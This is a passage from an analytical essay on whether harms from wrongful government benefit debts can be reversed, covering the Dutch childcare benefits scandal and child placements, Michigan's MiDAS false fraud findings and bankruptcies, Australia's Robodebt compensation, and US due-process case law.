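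Those are reasonable grounds for caution, but they also weaken the 2022 study. If the tax authority wronged some families before the recorded date, the scandal might already have reduced their incomes and left their insurance premiums unpaid in the "before" year. The matching would then have paired them with families who were equally poor for other reasons, and the comparison would have left out part of the damage. The 2025 letter therefore gives a reason to doubt the estimate itself, while the correction of January 2023 dealt with how to word it.

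### What families told the Hamer Commission

The inspectorate planned a qualitative second study to find out why wronged families had received orders and what could be learned. Several parties objected that inspectors who had missed the problem for years would be judging their own work. The minister eventually set up the Hamer Commission, whose members included people with personal experience of the scandal, a former juvenile court judge and academics from several disciplines.

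The Hamer Commission formally interviewed 35 children, many of them adults by then, and 64 parents. Researchers also analysed 74 anonymised case files from the courts, the Child Protection Board and youth protection agencies. In March 2025 the commission concluded that in almost all the families it had spoken to, the scandal had damaged life at home so badly that a child was eventually taken into care. It thought these children would probably not have been taken into care if the scandal's effects had been brought under control sooner.

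The study's account of how a demand for money could end with a child being placed in care is plausible. A family that lost the benefit usually lost its childcare too, so a parent had to stop working or studying just as the debt arrived. Most of the parents in the study had lost a job or a place on a course. Couples argued about money, and some separated. By the time a care worker visited, the home might have no curtains and a broken sofa, and an exhausted parent might be alone with quarrelling children. The workers seldom analysed the causes thoroughly. In one family, a child had gone begging because the parents had no money, and the begging became one of the arguments for placement.

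The commission found that about a quarter of the families had no significant problems before the first demand, and more than a quarter had problems that the parents were managing, although many people had assumed that these households were already troubled. It judged that without the demand, youth protection agencies would very probably have stayed out of the lives of families in both groups or needed milder measures. More than a quarter of the families already had serious problems, such as addiction, domestic violence or sexual abuse. For these families, the commission accepted that it is difficult to establish afterwards whether the child would have been placed anyway.

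Because of this last group, "almost all" is too strong if it means that the children would otherwise have stayed at home. It is easier to defend if it means that the scandal contributed to their removal. The evidence on the suicides linked to Robodebt also supports only a claim of contribution.

Another weakness of the interviews is that participants volunteered, after seeing invitations on a website, social media or postcards. The commission recruited largely from a list of families with court-ordered placements. Parents who blamed the scandal had more reason to come forward than parents who did not, and few people in their position would find it easy to blame themselves. The case files are an imperfect check on this because the care workers often knew little about where a family's debts had come from.

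### How both findings can be true

The statisticians asked whether orders had become more common in a large group, whereas the commission asked what had happened in particular families. For any one family, let Y₁ be 1 if a court imposes an order after the tax authority has wronged the parent, and 0 if it does not. Let Y₀ be the same for the life the family would have had if the tax authority had left it alone. The effect on that family is Y₁ − Y₀, and CBS estimated the average:

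average effect = mean of (Y₁ − Y₀)

A family that received an order only because of the scandal adds 1 to this sum, and a family whose outcome would have been the same either way adds 0. Nobody can observe one family's outcome both with and without the scandal. The statisticians used a matched family's outcome in place of the one they could not observe. The commission relied on people's memories of their lives before the demand and on its own judgement of how those lives would have continued.

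Suppose that 40 of the 4,100 families had an order that they would otherwise have avoided. The average effect would be just under one percentage point, within the study's margin of error. The statisticians would correctly report that they had found no evidence of an effect, even though the tax authority was to blame for those 40 orders.

Effects in opposite directions could also cancel out. Parents told the Hamer Commission about others who had fled abroad, for instance to Belgium, to escape the tax authority and youth protection. A family that left would probably have no further orders in the Dutch records, even if it would have received one had it stayed. If the scandal drove 20 such families abroad and led to orders for 20 others, the measured average effect would be zero, even though the scandal had changed the lives of all 40 families.

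Nobody can tell from the matched comparison whether Janet's son would have stayed at home, or calculate from the commission's interviews what share of placements the scandal caused. Calculating that share would take equally detailed research on wronged families who kept their children and on similar families who never received a wrongful demand. CBS and the inspectorate had both accepted from the start that the scandal might have led to orders in individual families, so the disagreement is narrower than the original headings made it look.

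The scandal very likely caused some placements and contributed to others, but the number is unknown. The evidence does not support attributing all 2,090 or 3,532 to the scandal, and the 2022 study does not prove that it caused none.

### Why cancelling the debt does not bring a child home

Placing a child in care is a harder case for the idea of reversibility than death, because it clearly can be undone in part. The tax authority demanded the money, but a court separately authorised the placement, so cancelling the debt leaves the court's decision in force. A judge deciding whether a child should return has to ask if the child would be safe at home now, and knowing whether the old debt was valid does not answer that.

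A placement may have been justified even if the debt that led to it was false. If a false debt has left a father too depressed to look after his daughter, she needs help regardless of who caused the depression. The commission answers that the family should have had help much earlier, so that nobody had to make this choice. That is persuasive, but it doesn't help a judge who has to decide about the daughter today.

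The debt could also make a child's return less likely. Some parents could not afford to visit their children, and the Hamer Commission found that agencies and judges sometimes took the missed visits as a sign that these parents had broken off contact or did not care enough about restoring it. Meanwhile the children grew apart from their parents, and some concluded that their parents were content with the arrangement.

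Ending a placement can still matter enormously. One young person told the commission they would not be alive if they had not been allowed to go home.

Many others lost that possibility because they grew up. According to CBS, 68 per cent of the children were 12 or older when they left home, 30 per cent were between 4 and 12, and 2 per cent were under 4. On 1 September 2023, 47 per cent of the children on the ministry's list were adults.

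If a child leaves home at age a and returns at age b, the share of their remaining childhood that they spend away is:

(b − a) ÷ (18 − a)

For a child who leaves at 4 and returns at 7, this is 3 ÷ 14, or about 21 per cent. For one who leaves at 14 and returns at 17, it is 3 ÷ 4, or 75 per cent. The formula shows how quickly a delay can leave a teenager too old to return as a child. Someone who was 14 when the Council of State changed its case law in October 2019 was about 18 when officials started matching names to find out which families were involved. The formula does not measure how harmful the separation is, and three years may well do more damage to a small child, who depends more on a parent's daily presence.

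### Which losses can be repaired

Schooling is probably the most repairable of the losses that the Hamer Commission describes. Many of the children ended up at a lower level of education than suited them, or left school without a diploma. A placement meant changing schools, and residential institutions offered only limited teaching. Someone who missed a diploma at 18 can still earn one at 25, and the state can pay for the course. That reverses the loss of the diploma but not of seven years of working life with it, though money can make up for much of the lost earnings. Some of the children had also used student loans to support their families, which left them with debts of their own and fewer chances to continue studying.

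Mental health is harder to judge. Many of the children still live with constant worry or panic attacks. The placement traumatised some of them, especially when the police turned up without warning and nobody explained what was happening. The commission calls these problems long-lasting and sometimes permanent. But treatment can help people with anxiety and trauma, and most of those on the ministry's list were under 25 in 2023, so it is too early to say who will recover. The commission also warns that they face a higher risk of chronic illness, but it bases this on general research into childhood stress, not on measurements of these children.

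Treatment is also hard to deliver because many of the children distrust the services that would provide it. They had been told that their parents could not care for them, and some later found out that this was untrue. But some spoke well of a support team for affected families, which they regarded as independent. Whether someone recovers may therefore depend partly on who offers the help, which a government can influence.

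The damage to family ties depended a good deal on what the children believed. Many thought that their parents had given them up or had really committed fraud, and remarks by youth protection workers, foster parents and judges sometimes reinforced these ideas. When the children learned that there had been no fraud, many came to see their parents as victims of the government. An official admission that the accusation was false can therefore repair some of the damage that a refund cannot. It can also be painful, because some of the children now feel guilty about having blamed their parents. One mother told the commission that her daughter knows nothing of the scandal and still believes her mother sent her away, a misunderstanding that might yet be corrected.

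But a family cannot simply carry on from where it stopped. One young person, whose mother had worked constantly to pay off the debts, said they had not really known her until recently. Another was taken away at 12 and spent three years with a foster family in Amsterdam, while their siblings were split among different homes. Hamer writes in her foreword that the children's relationships with their parents and siblings are often damaged beyond repair. According to the report's more cautious summary, the damage is often serious and sometimes irreparable. The summary fits the interviews better, since some of these families are slowly getting to know each other again.

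A parent told the commission that her eldest daughter had asked, "Mama, when do we get our childhood back?" The loss of that time is irreversible, even if the daughter finishes school, recovers from her anxiety and becomes close to her mother. The same is true for the girl in the invented case who came home at eight.

Whether the scandal inflicted that loss on a particular child depends on the home the child would otherwise have had. If the parents were coping until the first repayment demand arrived, the child lost years of ordinary family life. A child who would have faced violence at home even without the debt may have been better off in care.

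## How a wrong debt becomes a bankruptcy or a lost home

*Those Wronged By Unemployment System Get Their Chance* (Gorchow, 2019) reports that Michigan said it had repaid all 37,000 people it had wrongly accused of fraud. Some of them had filed for bankruptcy in the meantime, and lawyers reported that others had lost their homes. A full refund does not undo these losses, because they come from bills people couldn't pay while the state had their money.

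### From a fraud finding to bankruptcy

Nancy DeRocco, one of four workers Bridge Magazine interviewed in early 2017, went through most of the stages. She worked for a credit card processing company in suburban Detroit. The agency had decided it overpaid her by about US$3,000 in 2012, and penalties and interest raised its demand to more than US$14,000. It had posted notices to her online account, but she saw them only after her tax refunds had begun to disappear.

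Gerdes (2016) explained in *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases* that many people missed the 30-day deadline to appeal because the agency had posted the fraud accusation to an account they no longer used.

Anyone who was still unemployed also lost their benefit immediately, Carr reports. DeRocco had gone back to work and had no benefit to lose, but the agency could take her wages and tax refunds. Michigan Legal Help's *Garnishment of Tax Refunds* explains that the state's treasury can use all or part of a person's state tax refund to pay a debt to a state agency. The unemployment agency could also collect from federal refunds. It took more than US$2,000 of DeRocco's tax refunds. In the summer of 2015, at about the time it stopped making automatic fraud findings, it also began taking a quarter of her pay.

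DeRocco asked for a hardship waiver. The agency replied that her debt "cannot be waived" because it arose from fraud. She still did not know what she was supposed to have done, and the accusation disqualified her from the help for people who couldn't afford to repay. She filed for bankruptcy in October 2015. "The garnishment put me right over the edge," she told Bridge Magazine.

Bankruptcy normally erases most debts, but US law makes an exception for debts that arise from fraud. Gerdes, a bankruptcy lawyer, warned that if someone filed for bankruptcy after a fraud finding, the agency would probably sue to preserve the whole debt, including the penalty. A person with an alleged overpayment of US$6,000 could therefore still owe US$30,000 after bankruptcy had cleared their other debts.

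People had a strong incentive to settle debts they believed were false, because settling at least ended the garnishment, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Jobless Errors Forced Hundreds of Bankruptcies*. In February 2016 the court reduced DeRocco's balance from US$11,933.57 to just over US$3,300 and ordered her to pay US$200 a month. She might not recover that money even if the state later lost the lawsuit over MiDAS, because a court could treat her payments as voluntary.

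In remarks published in *Business Law e-Newsletter* (Calton, 2017), Walter Shapero, a recently retired bankruptcy judge, feared that judgments based on fraud would stay on people's credit reports for many years. He thought many debtors would lose these cases by default because they had no lawyer or had one who did not fully understand the problem. A poor credit report can stop someone from getting a mortgage or a lease long after the agency has withdrawn the accusation.

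People who contested the agency's claim in bankruptcy court had some protection. In 2016 Judge James Boyd refused to accept the agency's own finding as proof that a claimant, Barrid Green, had committed fraud, because the agency had made it without a hearing. He held a trial instead, and concluded that Green had deceived the agency by certifying every week that he had no work while he worked part-time for the city of Grand Rapids. All US$39,400 of Green's debt survived his bankruptcy.

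### The last point at which cancelling the debt was enough

Kevin Grifka, an electrician, got his money back in time. The software had spread the US$9,407 he earned before a layoff over a 13-week quarter, at about US$724 a week, so he appeared to have been paid in weeks when he had no work. Robodebt's income averaging made the same mistake over a longer period. The agency demanded nearly US$13,000 from Grifka and seized his federal tax refund of about US$8,500. In the summer of 2015, he received cheques for everything it had taken. He had spent a miserable Christmas worrying about the debt, but the repayment more or less restored his finances.

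Theresa Martin also recovered her money, but with more difficulty. Northern Express' *Unemployed and Under Attack* (2016) reports that the state demanded almost US$9,000 from her for US$2,000 in benefits, and that she took a year and a half to clear her name. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment as her weekly wage, while the employer reported what she had actually earned each week. After a judge dismissed the case, she had to call the agency every day to recover the US$5,200 she had already paid.

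Robert Nevins, who drives heavy equipment for the city of Lansing, fell behind on his bills after garnishment cut his take-home pay from US$1,000 a fortnight to about US$650. A judge ordered the agency to return US$6,000, but Nevins had spent US$2,000 on a lawyer to get that order. Cancelling the debt was no longer quite enough to make up for the harm, but the state could still have done so by paying his legal fees.

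DeRocco's loss was harder to repair because a court had by then acted on her bankruptcy filing. An agency can return money it still holds. But once a lender has foreclosed, a landlord has let the flat to somebody else or a court has recorded a bankruptcy, the agency needs that party's cooperation to undo the damage, and it may not get it. Cancelling DeRocco's debt would therefore have restored her financially only if the agency had done so before she filed for bankruptcy in October 2015. It had an obvious chance to look at her case before then, when she asked for the waiver and said she could not cope.

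For homeowners, a refund usually comes too late once the lender has foreclosed. A refund that arrives after one or two missed mortgage payments can still save the house if it also covers the late fees. Michigan law usually gives former owners about six months after a foreclosure sale to buy the house back, but that is little help to someone who has no savings left and whose wages the agency is garnishing.

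When Bridge Magazine interviewed Jason Doss, a Ford worker expecting his first child, the agency had taken more than US$14,000 from his pay and claimed he still owed nearly US$70,000. He was still making his mortgage payments, with difficulty, by using the extra 15 days his loan allowed each month. If the agency had cancelled the debt and repaid him then, he would probably have recovered financially, but the same remedy might not have been enough after a few missed payments.

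The agency's records showed what each person supposedly owed, but not when their rent was due or how much they had in the bank. Two people with identical debts could go bankrupt or lose their homes a year apart, and the agency would not normally know which of them was at more immediate risk.

### What the evidence shows about bankruptcies and homes

The only count of MiDAS bankruptcies is 1,100 people who filed after false accusations. An undated statement by Michigan House Democrats says the unemployment agency had revealed the figure the day before. Gorchow gives the same figure and a total of 37,000 people wrongly accused, so about 3 per cent of them filed. FOX 2's *Michigan residents wrongly accused of unemployment fraud by glitch* credits the figure to a Michigan Supreme Court document. All three probably repeat a single count, so their agreement adds little evidence.

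Gorchow points out that it is unclear how many of the 1,100 filed for bankruptcy because of the debt and how many had other reasons. People who have recently been unemployed are more likely than most to have money problems anyway. If 0.5 per cent of the 37,000 people would have gone bankrupt each year regardless (an invented rate), that would account for 185 bankruptcies a year, or 740 over four years, leaving about 360 of the 1,100 to attribute to MiDAS. A lower background rate would leave more, and a rate of 0.75 per cent would leave almost none.

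DeRocco's case shows that garnishment could push someone into bankruptcy, and the number of bankruptcy cases gives some reason to think she was not alone. *Inside Michigan's faulty unemployment system that hit thousands with fraud* cites a local bankruptcy lawyer who had as many as 30 cases tied to agency debts in 2015, up from at most one such client a year. The American Bankruptcy Institute describes an explosion in the number of cases the state brought in bankruptcy court to recover benefits. But some of this increase would have happened even if MiDAS had bankrupted nobody, because when an agency accuses many more people of fraud, more of those who go bankrupt for other reasons will owe it money.

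The evidence on lost homes is even weaker, because nobody has published a count. In Michigan Public's *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (2017), Jennifer Lord, the lawyer who brought the class action against the agency, spoke of people losing their homes. Democratic legislators mentioned foreclosures when they criticised the refunds in 2017, and Carr lists foreclosures and repossessed vehicles without giving numbers. A columnist in Michigan Public's *The state has taken steps to fix wrongful insurance fraud penalties* wrote that families had lost homes, but said nobody yet knew how many. None of the four workers in Bridge Magazine's article reported losing a home.

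Lord knew her clients' circumstances, but she was also arguing for compensation for them, and the legislators were attacking a rival administration. The claim is still quite likely to be true. It would be surprising if nobody had lost a home as a result, among tens of thousands of people, many of them recently out of work and some facing demands larger than their annual income. But no reliable total exists for the homes lost because of MiDAS or the bankruptcies it caused.

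Researchers could learn more by matching the agency's list of accused people with foreclosure records and bankruptcy filings, then comparing the accused people with similar claimants whom the system had not accused. Shapero noted that only the state could identify everyone involved. The longer the state waits, the harder it will be to trace people who have moved.

The Australian evidence has a stronger source, a royal commission that heard from people affected and could test what they said. Information Age quotes its finding that people "took out loans, depleted their superannuation [compulsory retirement savings], or used credit cards" to pay their Robodebt debts. But the finding is no more precise, as it doesn't say how many people did this.

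Someone who borrows or withdraws retirement savings to pay a false debt loses interest or investment growth that cancelling the debt does not restore. The government recovered an average of about A$1,970 per person. Someone who put that on a credit card at 20 per cent, and paid only the interest, would lose about A$394 a year. If someone withdrew A$5,000 from a retirement fund thirty years before retiring, and reinvested a A$5,000 refund five years later, the refund would grow to about A$16,900 at 5 per cent a year. Left in the fund, the original money would have grown to about A$21,600. Both losses are reversible if someone calculates them. The government could restore the missing A$4,700 in retirement savings by adding five years' growth to the refund, as long as the person can afford to reinvest the full amount and the rules allow it.

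### How delay multiplies the losses

A simple model shows how these losses depend on when a system stops:

irreversible losses = wrong decisions per month × months until the halt × share ending in a loss that cannot be restored

MiDAS made about 40,000 false findings between October 2013 and August 2015, or about 1,740 a month over 23 calendar months, counting both the first and the last. At that rate, if the agency had stopped after six months, it would have made about 10,400 false findings and spared roughly 29,600 people.

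A halt that early was at least conceivable. Steve Gray, a University of Michigan law professor who specialised in unemployment cases, told Bridge Magazine that agency staff had warned him in 2014 about letting the computer make these decisions, and that they were making no progress with their own managers.

The calculation assumes an even rate, but the available figures conflict on whether the rate rose or fell. Federal data in Bridge Magazine's article show 7,164 fraud cases in Michigan in 2013, 23,385 in 2014 and 25,472 in 2015, which suggests that the system started slowly. The state auditor's figures, which Gerdes reproduces, suggest that the rate fell, because they show 60,324 fraud findings by the end of March 2015, while the agency's later review covered only 62,784 cases for the whole period. The two sets of figures must measure different things, since the federal total for all three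 years is smaller than the auditor's for eighteen months.

| Assumed pace of the false findings | False findings made in the first six months |
|---|---|
| Even over 23 months | About 10,400 |
| In proportion to the federal yearly figures | About 6,000 |
| In proportion to the auditor's figures | About 12,800 |

The second and third rows are rough because they assume that the same share of findings was false throughout. The second also assumes that cases were spread evenly within each year and that all the 2015 cases came before the halt. Even so, under any of the three assumptions, a halt after six months would have prevented about two-thirds or more of the false findings.

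If 3 per cent of false findings ended in an irreversible loss, the even rate would give 1,200 such losses over the full period and about 310 after six months. But the share rises the longer each decision stands, because people who can usually get through a month of lost income can rarely get through a year of it. Nevins was losing about US$350 a fortnight. A household in his position with US$3,000 in savings and nothing to spare in its budget would run out of money after about four months and then start missing payments.

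Delay also removes remedies. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that people lost their property on the day the agency took their refunds or garnished their wages, as Justia's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* summarises. They had six months from that day to start a claim for damages. Karl Williams, one of the three plaintiffs, missed that deadline. He was still losing part of his wages in July 2017, according to Michigan Public's *"Harsh result" state says* (2017).

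Suppose that in each month a false finding stands, there is a chance h that it leads to an irreversible loss. The share of findings that have caused such a loss after d months is:

share = 1 − (1 − h)^d

With an invented h of 0.2 per cent, the share is 1.2 per cent after six months and 4.7 per cent after two years. The share is probably too low for long delays, because h should rise once people have spent their savings.

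The harm here depends on how long each decision stands, and many of MiDAS's findings stayed in force after it stopped issuing them automatically. DeRocco went bankrupt about two months after that halt. The agency took US$196.36 from Doss on 3 February 2017, almost eighteen months after the halt. Three weeks earlier, a federal judge had ordered it to suspend collection but had given it 45 days to comply.

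The two delays multiply each other's effect on losses. If all 40,000 false findings had stood until the agency finished its review in August 2017, each would have lasted about 35 months on average, and at the invented rate they would have led to about 2,700 irreversible losses. If the agency had instead stopped making findings after six months and cancelled them all six months later, 10,400 false findings would have stood for an average of nine months and led to about 190 losses. The number of false findings falls by roughly three-quarters, but the losses fall by about 93 per cent. The agency actually cancelled some findings, including Grifka's, well before August 2017, so 2,700 is an upper estimate even if the invented rate is right.

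### Why the law often treats lost money as repairable

Someone facing garnishment over a false debt could ask a court to stop it at once, but American courts are reluctant to do so when the loss is financial. They generally reserve urgent orders for irreparable harm, and they assume a later judgment can return lost money. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), a federal employee wanted to keep her job while she challenged her dismissal. The US Supreme Court held that a temporary loss of income was not normally irreparable, even if the person had too little in savings and suffered severely as a result.

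This rule works well enough for a company that can borrow to cover a shortfall, but badly for people with no savings, because it classifies the loss by what the other side took and ignores what the person could not pay as a result. Under this rule, DeRocco had lost a quarter of her pay, which could be repaid. The bankruptcy would count only if a court was willing to consider the consequences of losing that pay.

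The Supreme Court had been more willing to consider the further consequences of a loss when deciding what the Constitution requires before the government takes something away. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deprive anyone of property without due process of law. In *Sniadach v. Family Finance Corporation* (1969), the Court struck down a Wisconsin procedure that let a private creditor freeze part of a worker's wages before any hearing on the debt, partly because losing the wages could ruin a family.

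*Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) applied similar reasoning to welfare. New York City gave recipients notice and a chance to object in writing before it stopped their payments, but held a full hearing only afterwards. The Court ruled that the hearing had to come first, and that recipients must be able to speak for themselves and question the witnesses against them. A person who is entitled to welfare may have nothing else to live on, so a wrong decision can leave them destitute while they wait for a correction. They must also spend time finding food and rent money, which makes it harder to fight the decision.

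The city objected that it would have to keep paying people who turned out to be ineligible. The Court accepted that this would happen and that the city would often never recover the money, but thought prompt hearings could keep the cost down. Justice Black, dissenting, warned that if governments could not quickly stop paying people, they would investigate for longer before paying anyone, and people in real need would wait longer for their first payment.

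Six years later the Court reached the opposite result for disability benefits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), George Eldridge argued that the government should have given him a hearing before it stopped his payments. The Court weighed three things: the importance of what the person stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far extra procedure would reduce it, and the cost of that procedure to the government. It decided that a hearing afterwards was enough. Disability benefits did not depend on being poor, so recipients were less likely to be left with nothing. Decisions to stop benefits rested largely on written medical reports, which the Court considered fairly reliable, and anyone who won at the later hearing would receive all the missed payments.

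Justice Brennan wrote in his dissent that Eldridge's family had meanwhile lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession, and that Eldridge, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed. The majority itself had noted that more than a year could pass between the end of the payments and a final decision. Back payments could return Eldridge's money but not necessarily his house, so the Court's argument was weakest where it assumed that a late correction would be complete.

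Many of the people accused through MiDAS had jobs by the time the agency collected, so they were less exposed than the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*. But intent to deceive is much harder to judge from paperwork than a medical condition, and most of the system's fraud findings were wrong. The *Mathews* test, which favoured the government in Eldridge's case, would therefore probably count against Michigan.

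In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages if they proved that the agency had taken their property without due process. The parties settled before trial, so no court has finally decided whether it had.

### Whether to collect while the person can still object

In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman, after whom the case is named, that he owed US$19,910. He protested through its website before the deadline. The office that hears appeals sent the matter back to the agency without a hearing. In June 2015, with his protest still unresolved, the agency seized his tax refund. When it eventually reviewed the information he had submitted, it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and had not misled anyone. In September it declared its earlier findings void, and it later returned his money.

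The agency took Bauserman's refund before review and gained nothing by it, because it had to return the money a few months later. He seems to have escaped lasting damage, but the agency could not have known that he would when it took the refund.

The obvious alternative is to suspend collection until the appeal ends. Michigan later did this on a large scale for people it said it had overpaid during the pandemic. In April 2022 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced that it was pausing new wage garnishments and seizures of state tax refunds in about 398,000 cases while it checked who qualified for a waiver (*UIA temporarily pauses new wage garnishments, state tax refund intercepts*, 2022). That June a judge ordered it to stop collecting from some people who had not exhausted their appeals (Michigan Public, *Judge grants preliminary injunction in lawsuit challenging UIA overpayments*,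 2022). Michigan Public (2022) reported in August that he had extended the order to everyone contesting an overpayment.

If the state suspends collection during an appeal, it receives money later, and some people who do owe it will move away or spend what they have before the appeal ends. If the suspension is automatic, people also have a reason to appeal debts they know are correct, which lengthens the queue for everyone else.

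A rough version of the test in *Mathews* can set these costs against the harm. Let p be the chance that a contested debt is wrong, H the average lasting harm to a wrongly charged person if the agency collects during the appeal, and c the cost to the state of waiting when the debt is right. Suspension is worthwhile if:

p × H > (1 − p) × c

Suppose the state claims a debt of US$5,000 and an appeal lasts six months. At 4 per cent a year, the delay costs the state US$100. If waiting also raises the chance that the state never collects by 5 percentage points, that adds US$250, so c is US$350. If collection gives a wrongly charged person a 2 per cent chance of losing a home, which they value at US$100,000 more than anything they would get in return, H is US$2,000.

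If 85 per cent of the contested debts are wrong, suspending collection is worthwhile as long as H is more than about US$62, which it easily is. If only 5 per cent are wrong, H would have to be more than US$6,650, and the state does better by collecting. An agency that is usually right therefore has a decent argument for collecting during appeals. Michigan's agency presumably believed in 2014 that it was usually right, and it discovered its mistake only when it reviewed its findings.

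The option value of waiting is highest in a new system's first months, when its error rate is hardest to know because no one has checked a fair sample of its decisions. The calculation leaves out this value and anything about a home that money could not replace, so it probably understates the case for waiting.

A state could reduce the cost of this protection without giving it up. It could hear cases faster and charge interest on debts that an appeal confirms, to discourage appeals made only to gain time. It could also collect the alleged overpayment during an appeal but leave the penalty until afterwards. In DeRocco's case, that would have limited the immediate demand to about US$3,000 plus interest. Suspending collection only for people in hardship would be cheaper, but the rule would have to include people accused of fraud. Otherwise, the agency could refuse them for the same reason it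 refused DeRocco.

Suspending collection during an appeal doesn't help people who don't know they have anything to appeal. Doss learned of his debt from a smaller paycheque in March 2015, when the agency was already demanding US$84,000. Nevins found out by checking a savings account after the agency had taken US$4,000 from it. The 2017 federal settlement addressed this problem more directly by requiring the agency to give people proper notice of an accusation and a chance to respond before it began to collect.

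## What refunds and compensation can restore

An agency that has collected a false debt can refund the money and pay compensation for the harm. Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands have done both, and the Netherlands may also have paid thousands of people whom its tax authority never wronged. How much a payment can put right depends on what the person lost, and lawyers and philosophers have long disagreed about what a remedy should achieve.

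### What a remedy is for

The usual starting point in law is a 1928 judgment by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. In 1922 Poland had taken over a nitrate plant at Chorzów, in a part of Upper Silesia it had just acquired from Germany, and Germany sued on behalf of the companies that had owned and run the plant. The court held that reparation must "as far as possible, wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". It should recreate the situation that would probably have existed without the act, which is the same standard as restoration. Lawyers call the most direct way of meeting this standard restitution, which means giving back the thing itself.

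The court said that if restitution is impossible, the wrongdoer must pay what the thing was worth, plus damages for any loss the price does not cover. Both sides agreed that Poland could no longer return the factory, so they argued about money. Payment works reasonably well for a company, which owns a factory for the money it earns. It is much harder to decide what sum would match the four years a mother lost with her daughter.

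In *Theories of Compensation* (1989), the philosopher Robert Goodin distinguished two kinds of compensation. One gives people new means to the ends they already had, as when someone who has lost a leg gets an artificial one and can walk to work again. The other offers them different ends and tries to leave them as well off overall as they were, as when someone who has been bereaved gets a free Mediterranean cruise. Goodin thought it better to replace the means, because people build their lives around particular projects and attachments. He also thought governments should be reluctant to impose losses for which they can offer only different ends.

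A refund with interest almost fully makes up for the lost money if people can still do what they wanted it for. If it is too late for that, they can only spend the refund on something else. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, had just finished maternity leave in 2017 when Centrelink took A$11,500 from her bank account, although she had agreed to a payment plan. Canberra Daily reports that she could then not afford medical care for her daughter, who was unwell. A later refund could return the A$11,500, but her daughter had needed the care in 2017.

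Compensation can only partly make up for the loss of a home or business. Margreet ten Pas, a mother caught up in the Dutch benefits scandal, lost her farm and her dog kennel and lived for years in a holiday home in the woods, according to NL Times' *Children in benefits scandal sue Dutch state for compensation* (2025). The State could buy her another farm, which would let her carry on if she mainly wants to farm and keep dogs, but it would not make up for the years she spent in the holiday home.

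When parents have lost years with a child, the State can offer little except help with other things. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* features a father whose two daughters came home after almost eleven and almost twelve years in foster care. He had counted the months, and called it time you can never get back. Money could pay for a therapist or a long holiday together, and both may be worth having. When someone has died, any payment goes to other people for their own losses.

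### Does accepting money show that it was enough?

People often accept money for grave losses, as when bereaved families settle lawsuits or miners take dangerous jobs for higher pay. If someone says a payment has made them whole, it seems presumptuous to tell them it has not.

Accepting a payment usually shows only that it was better than the alternative. Someone who takes A$20,000 for a ruined year can't get the year back, so their only other option is to go without the money. Pay for dangerous work is not much better evidence that money can make up for a harm. Suppose a miner accepts an extra US$1,000 a year for a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying. An economist can divide the pay by the risk and value a death at US$10 million, which is useful for deciding how much to spend on mine safety. It doesn't follow that the miner would agree to die for US$10 million, and very few people would.

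The objection does hold for things that people valued only as money, and for a couple who would have accepted a replacement house beforehand. But the governments running these schemes have not claimed that money fully compensates everyone. In *Toeslagen* (2026), a series of letters to parliament, the Dutch finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) accepted that for some parents and children no sum can fully make good the mistakes of the past. In *Minder beloven, meer doen*, a government-commissioned review of the Dutch scheme, Van Dam, Dortmans and Sibma (2025) wrote that lost years, unlike money, cannot be given back, and that parliament and the cabinet should stop promising to repair the damage.

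### What Australia paid

The Australian government refunded the robodebt money it had collected and cancelled the unpaid debts. In 2022 it also paid about A$112 million under the first class action settlement, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. That is about 15 per cent of the A$751 million it had collected, or roughly three years' simple interest at 5 per cent. The payment therefore compensated people for the time they were without the money, but hardly for the hardship this caused them.

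The claimants' lawyers went back to court in September 2024 because, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, the royal commission had since obtained important evidence that nobody on their side had seen when they settled. On 23 June 2026 the court approved a second settlement for a further A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*. That is fewer than three in ten people with an unlawful debt. Those who missed the deadline get nothing more, but are still bound by the settlement unless they opted out.

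An equal split would give each registered claimant A$3,800. The applicants proposed paying A$71.25 million of the total to the company that funded the lawsuit, which would reduce the average to about A$3,230.

Claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. Under the proposed terms, someone who had paid a debt based wholly on averaging would get a fixed A$750 to A$1,750 without proving any further loss. An individual assessment could bring up to A$20,000 for distress and inconvenience that followed from a financial loss, and up to A$50,000 for personal injury, including psychiatric illness. Claimants need evidence for an individual assessment, and the award could still be smaller than their loss because it depends on how much everyone else claims. The lawyers expect to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start on the individual ones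 in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme's first false debts.

Anyone still on income support has to tell Centrelink if their savings change, so compensation for one false debt could affect a later benefit.

The scheme sensibly requires claimants to show only that the debt materially contributed to the harm, a test that suits the evidence available for the suicides. If a debt materially contributed to someone's death, the estate can recover reasonable funeral costs. A person who was close to them can also claim, but only for a recognised psychiatric illness to which the death contributed, not for grief alone.

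### How a time limit shrank the Michigan class

Michigan announced about US$20.8 million in refunds in 2017. Five years later it agreed to pay another US$20 million to settle the lawsuit over MiDAS, but most of the people it had accused got none of that money. Bridge Michigan (2024) reported about 3,200 people in the class when a judge gave the settlement final approval, or about 8 per cent of the 40,000 people the state had wrongly accused through MiDAS.

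The six-month limit that excluded Karl Williams explains much of the difference. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the six months began when the agency first took a person's money. Grant Bauserman's lawyers filed the claim in September 2015, so the class could include only people whose money the agency first collected on or after 9 March 2015, as the State of Michigan explained when it announced the settlement.

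Suppose MiDAS accused two people on the same day in 2014, and the agency took the first person's tax refund in February 2015 and the second person's in April. Only the second person could join, even if the agency went on garnishing the first person's wages for years. MiDAS issued automatic findings for 22 months, 17 of them before March 2015. The ruling therefore tended to exclude the people who had been without their money the longest and who probably had the most serious losses.

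Time limits make people bring claims while witnesses still remember and files still exist, and they let a government know what it owes. But in this case the evidence still existed. The mediator who helped the two sides settle had detailed records of how many people the system had affected, how much money the agency had seized and how much it had returned.

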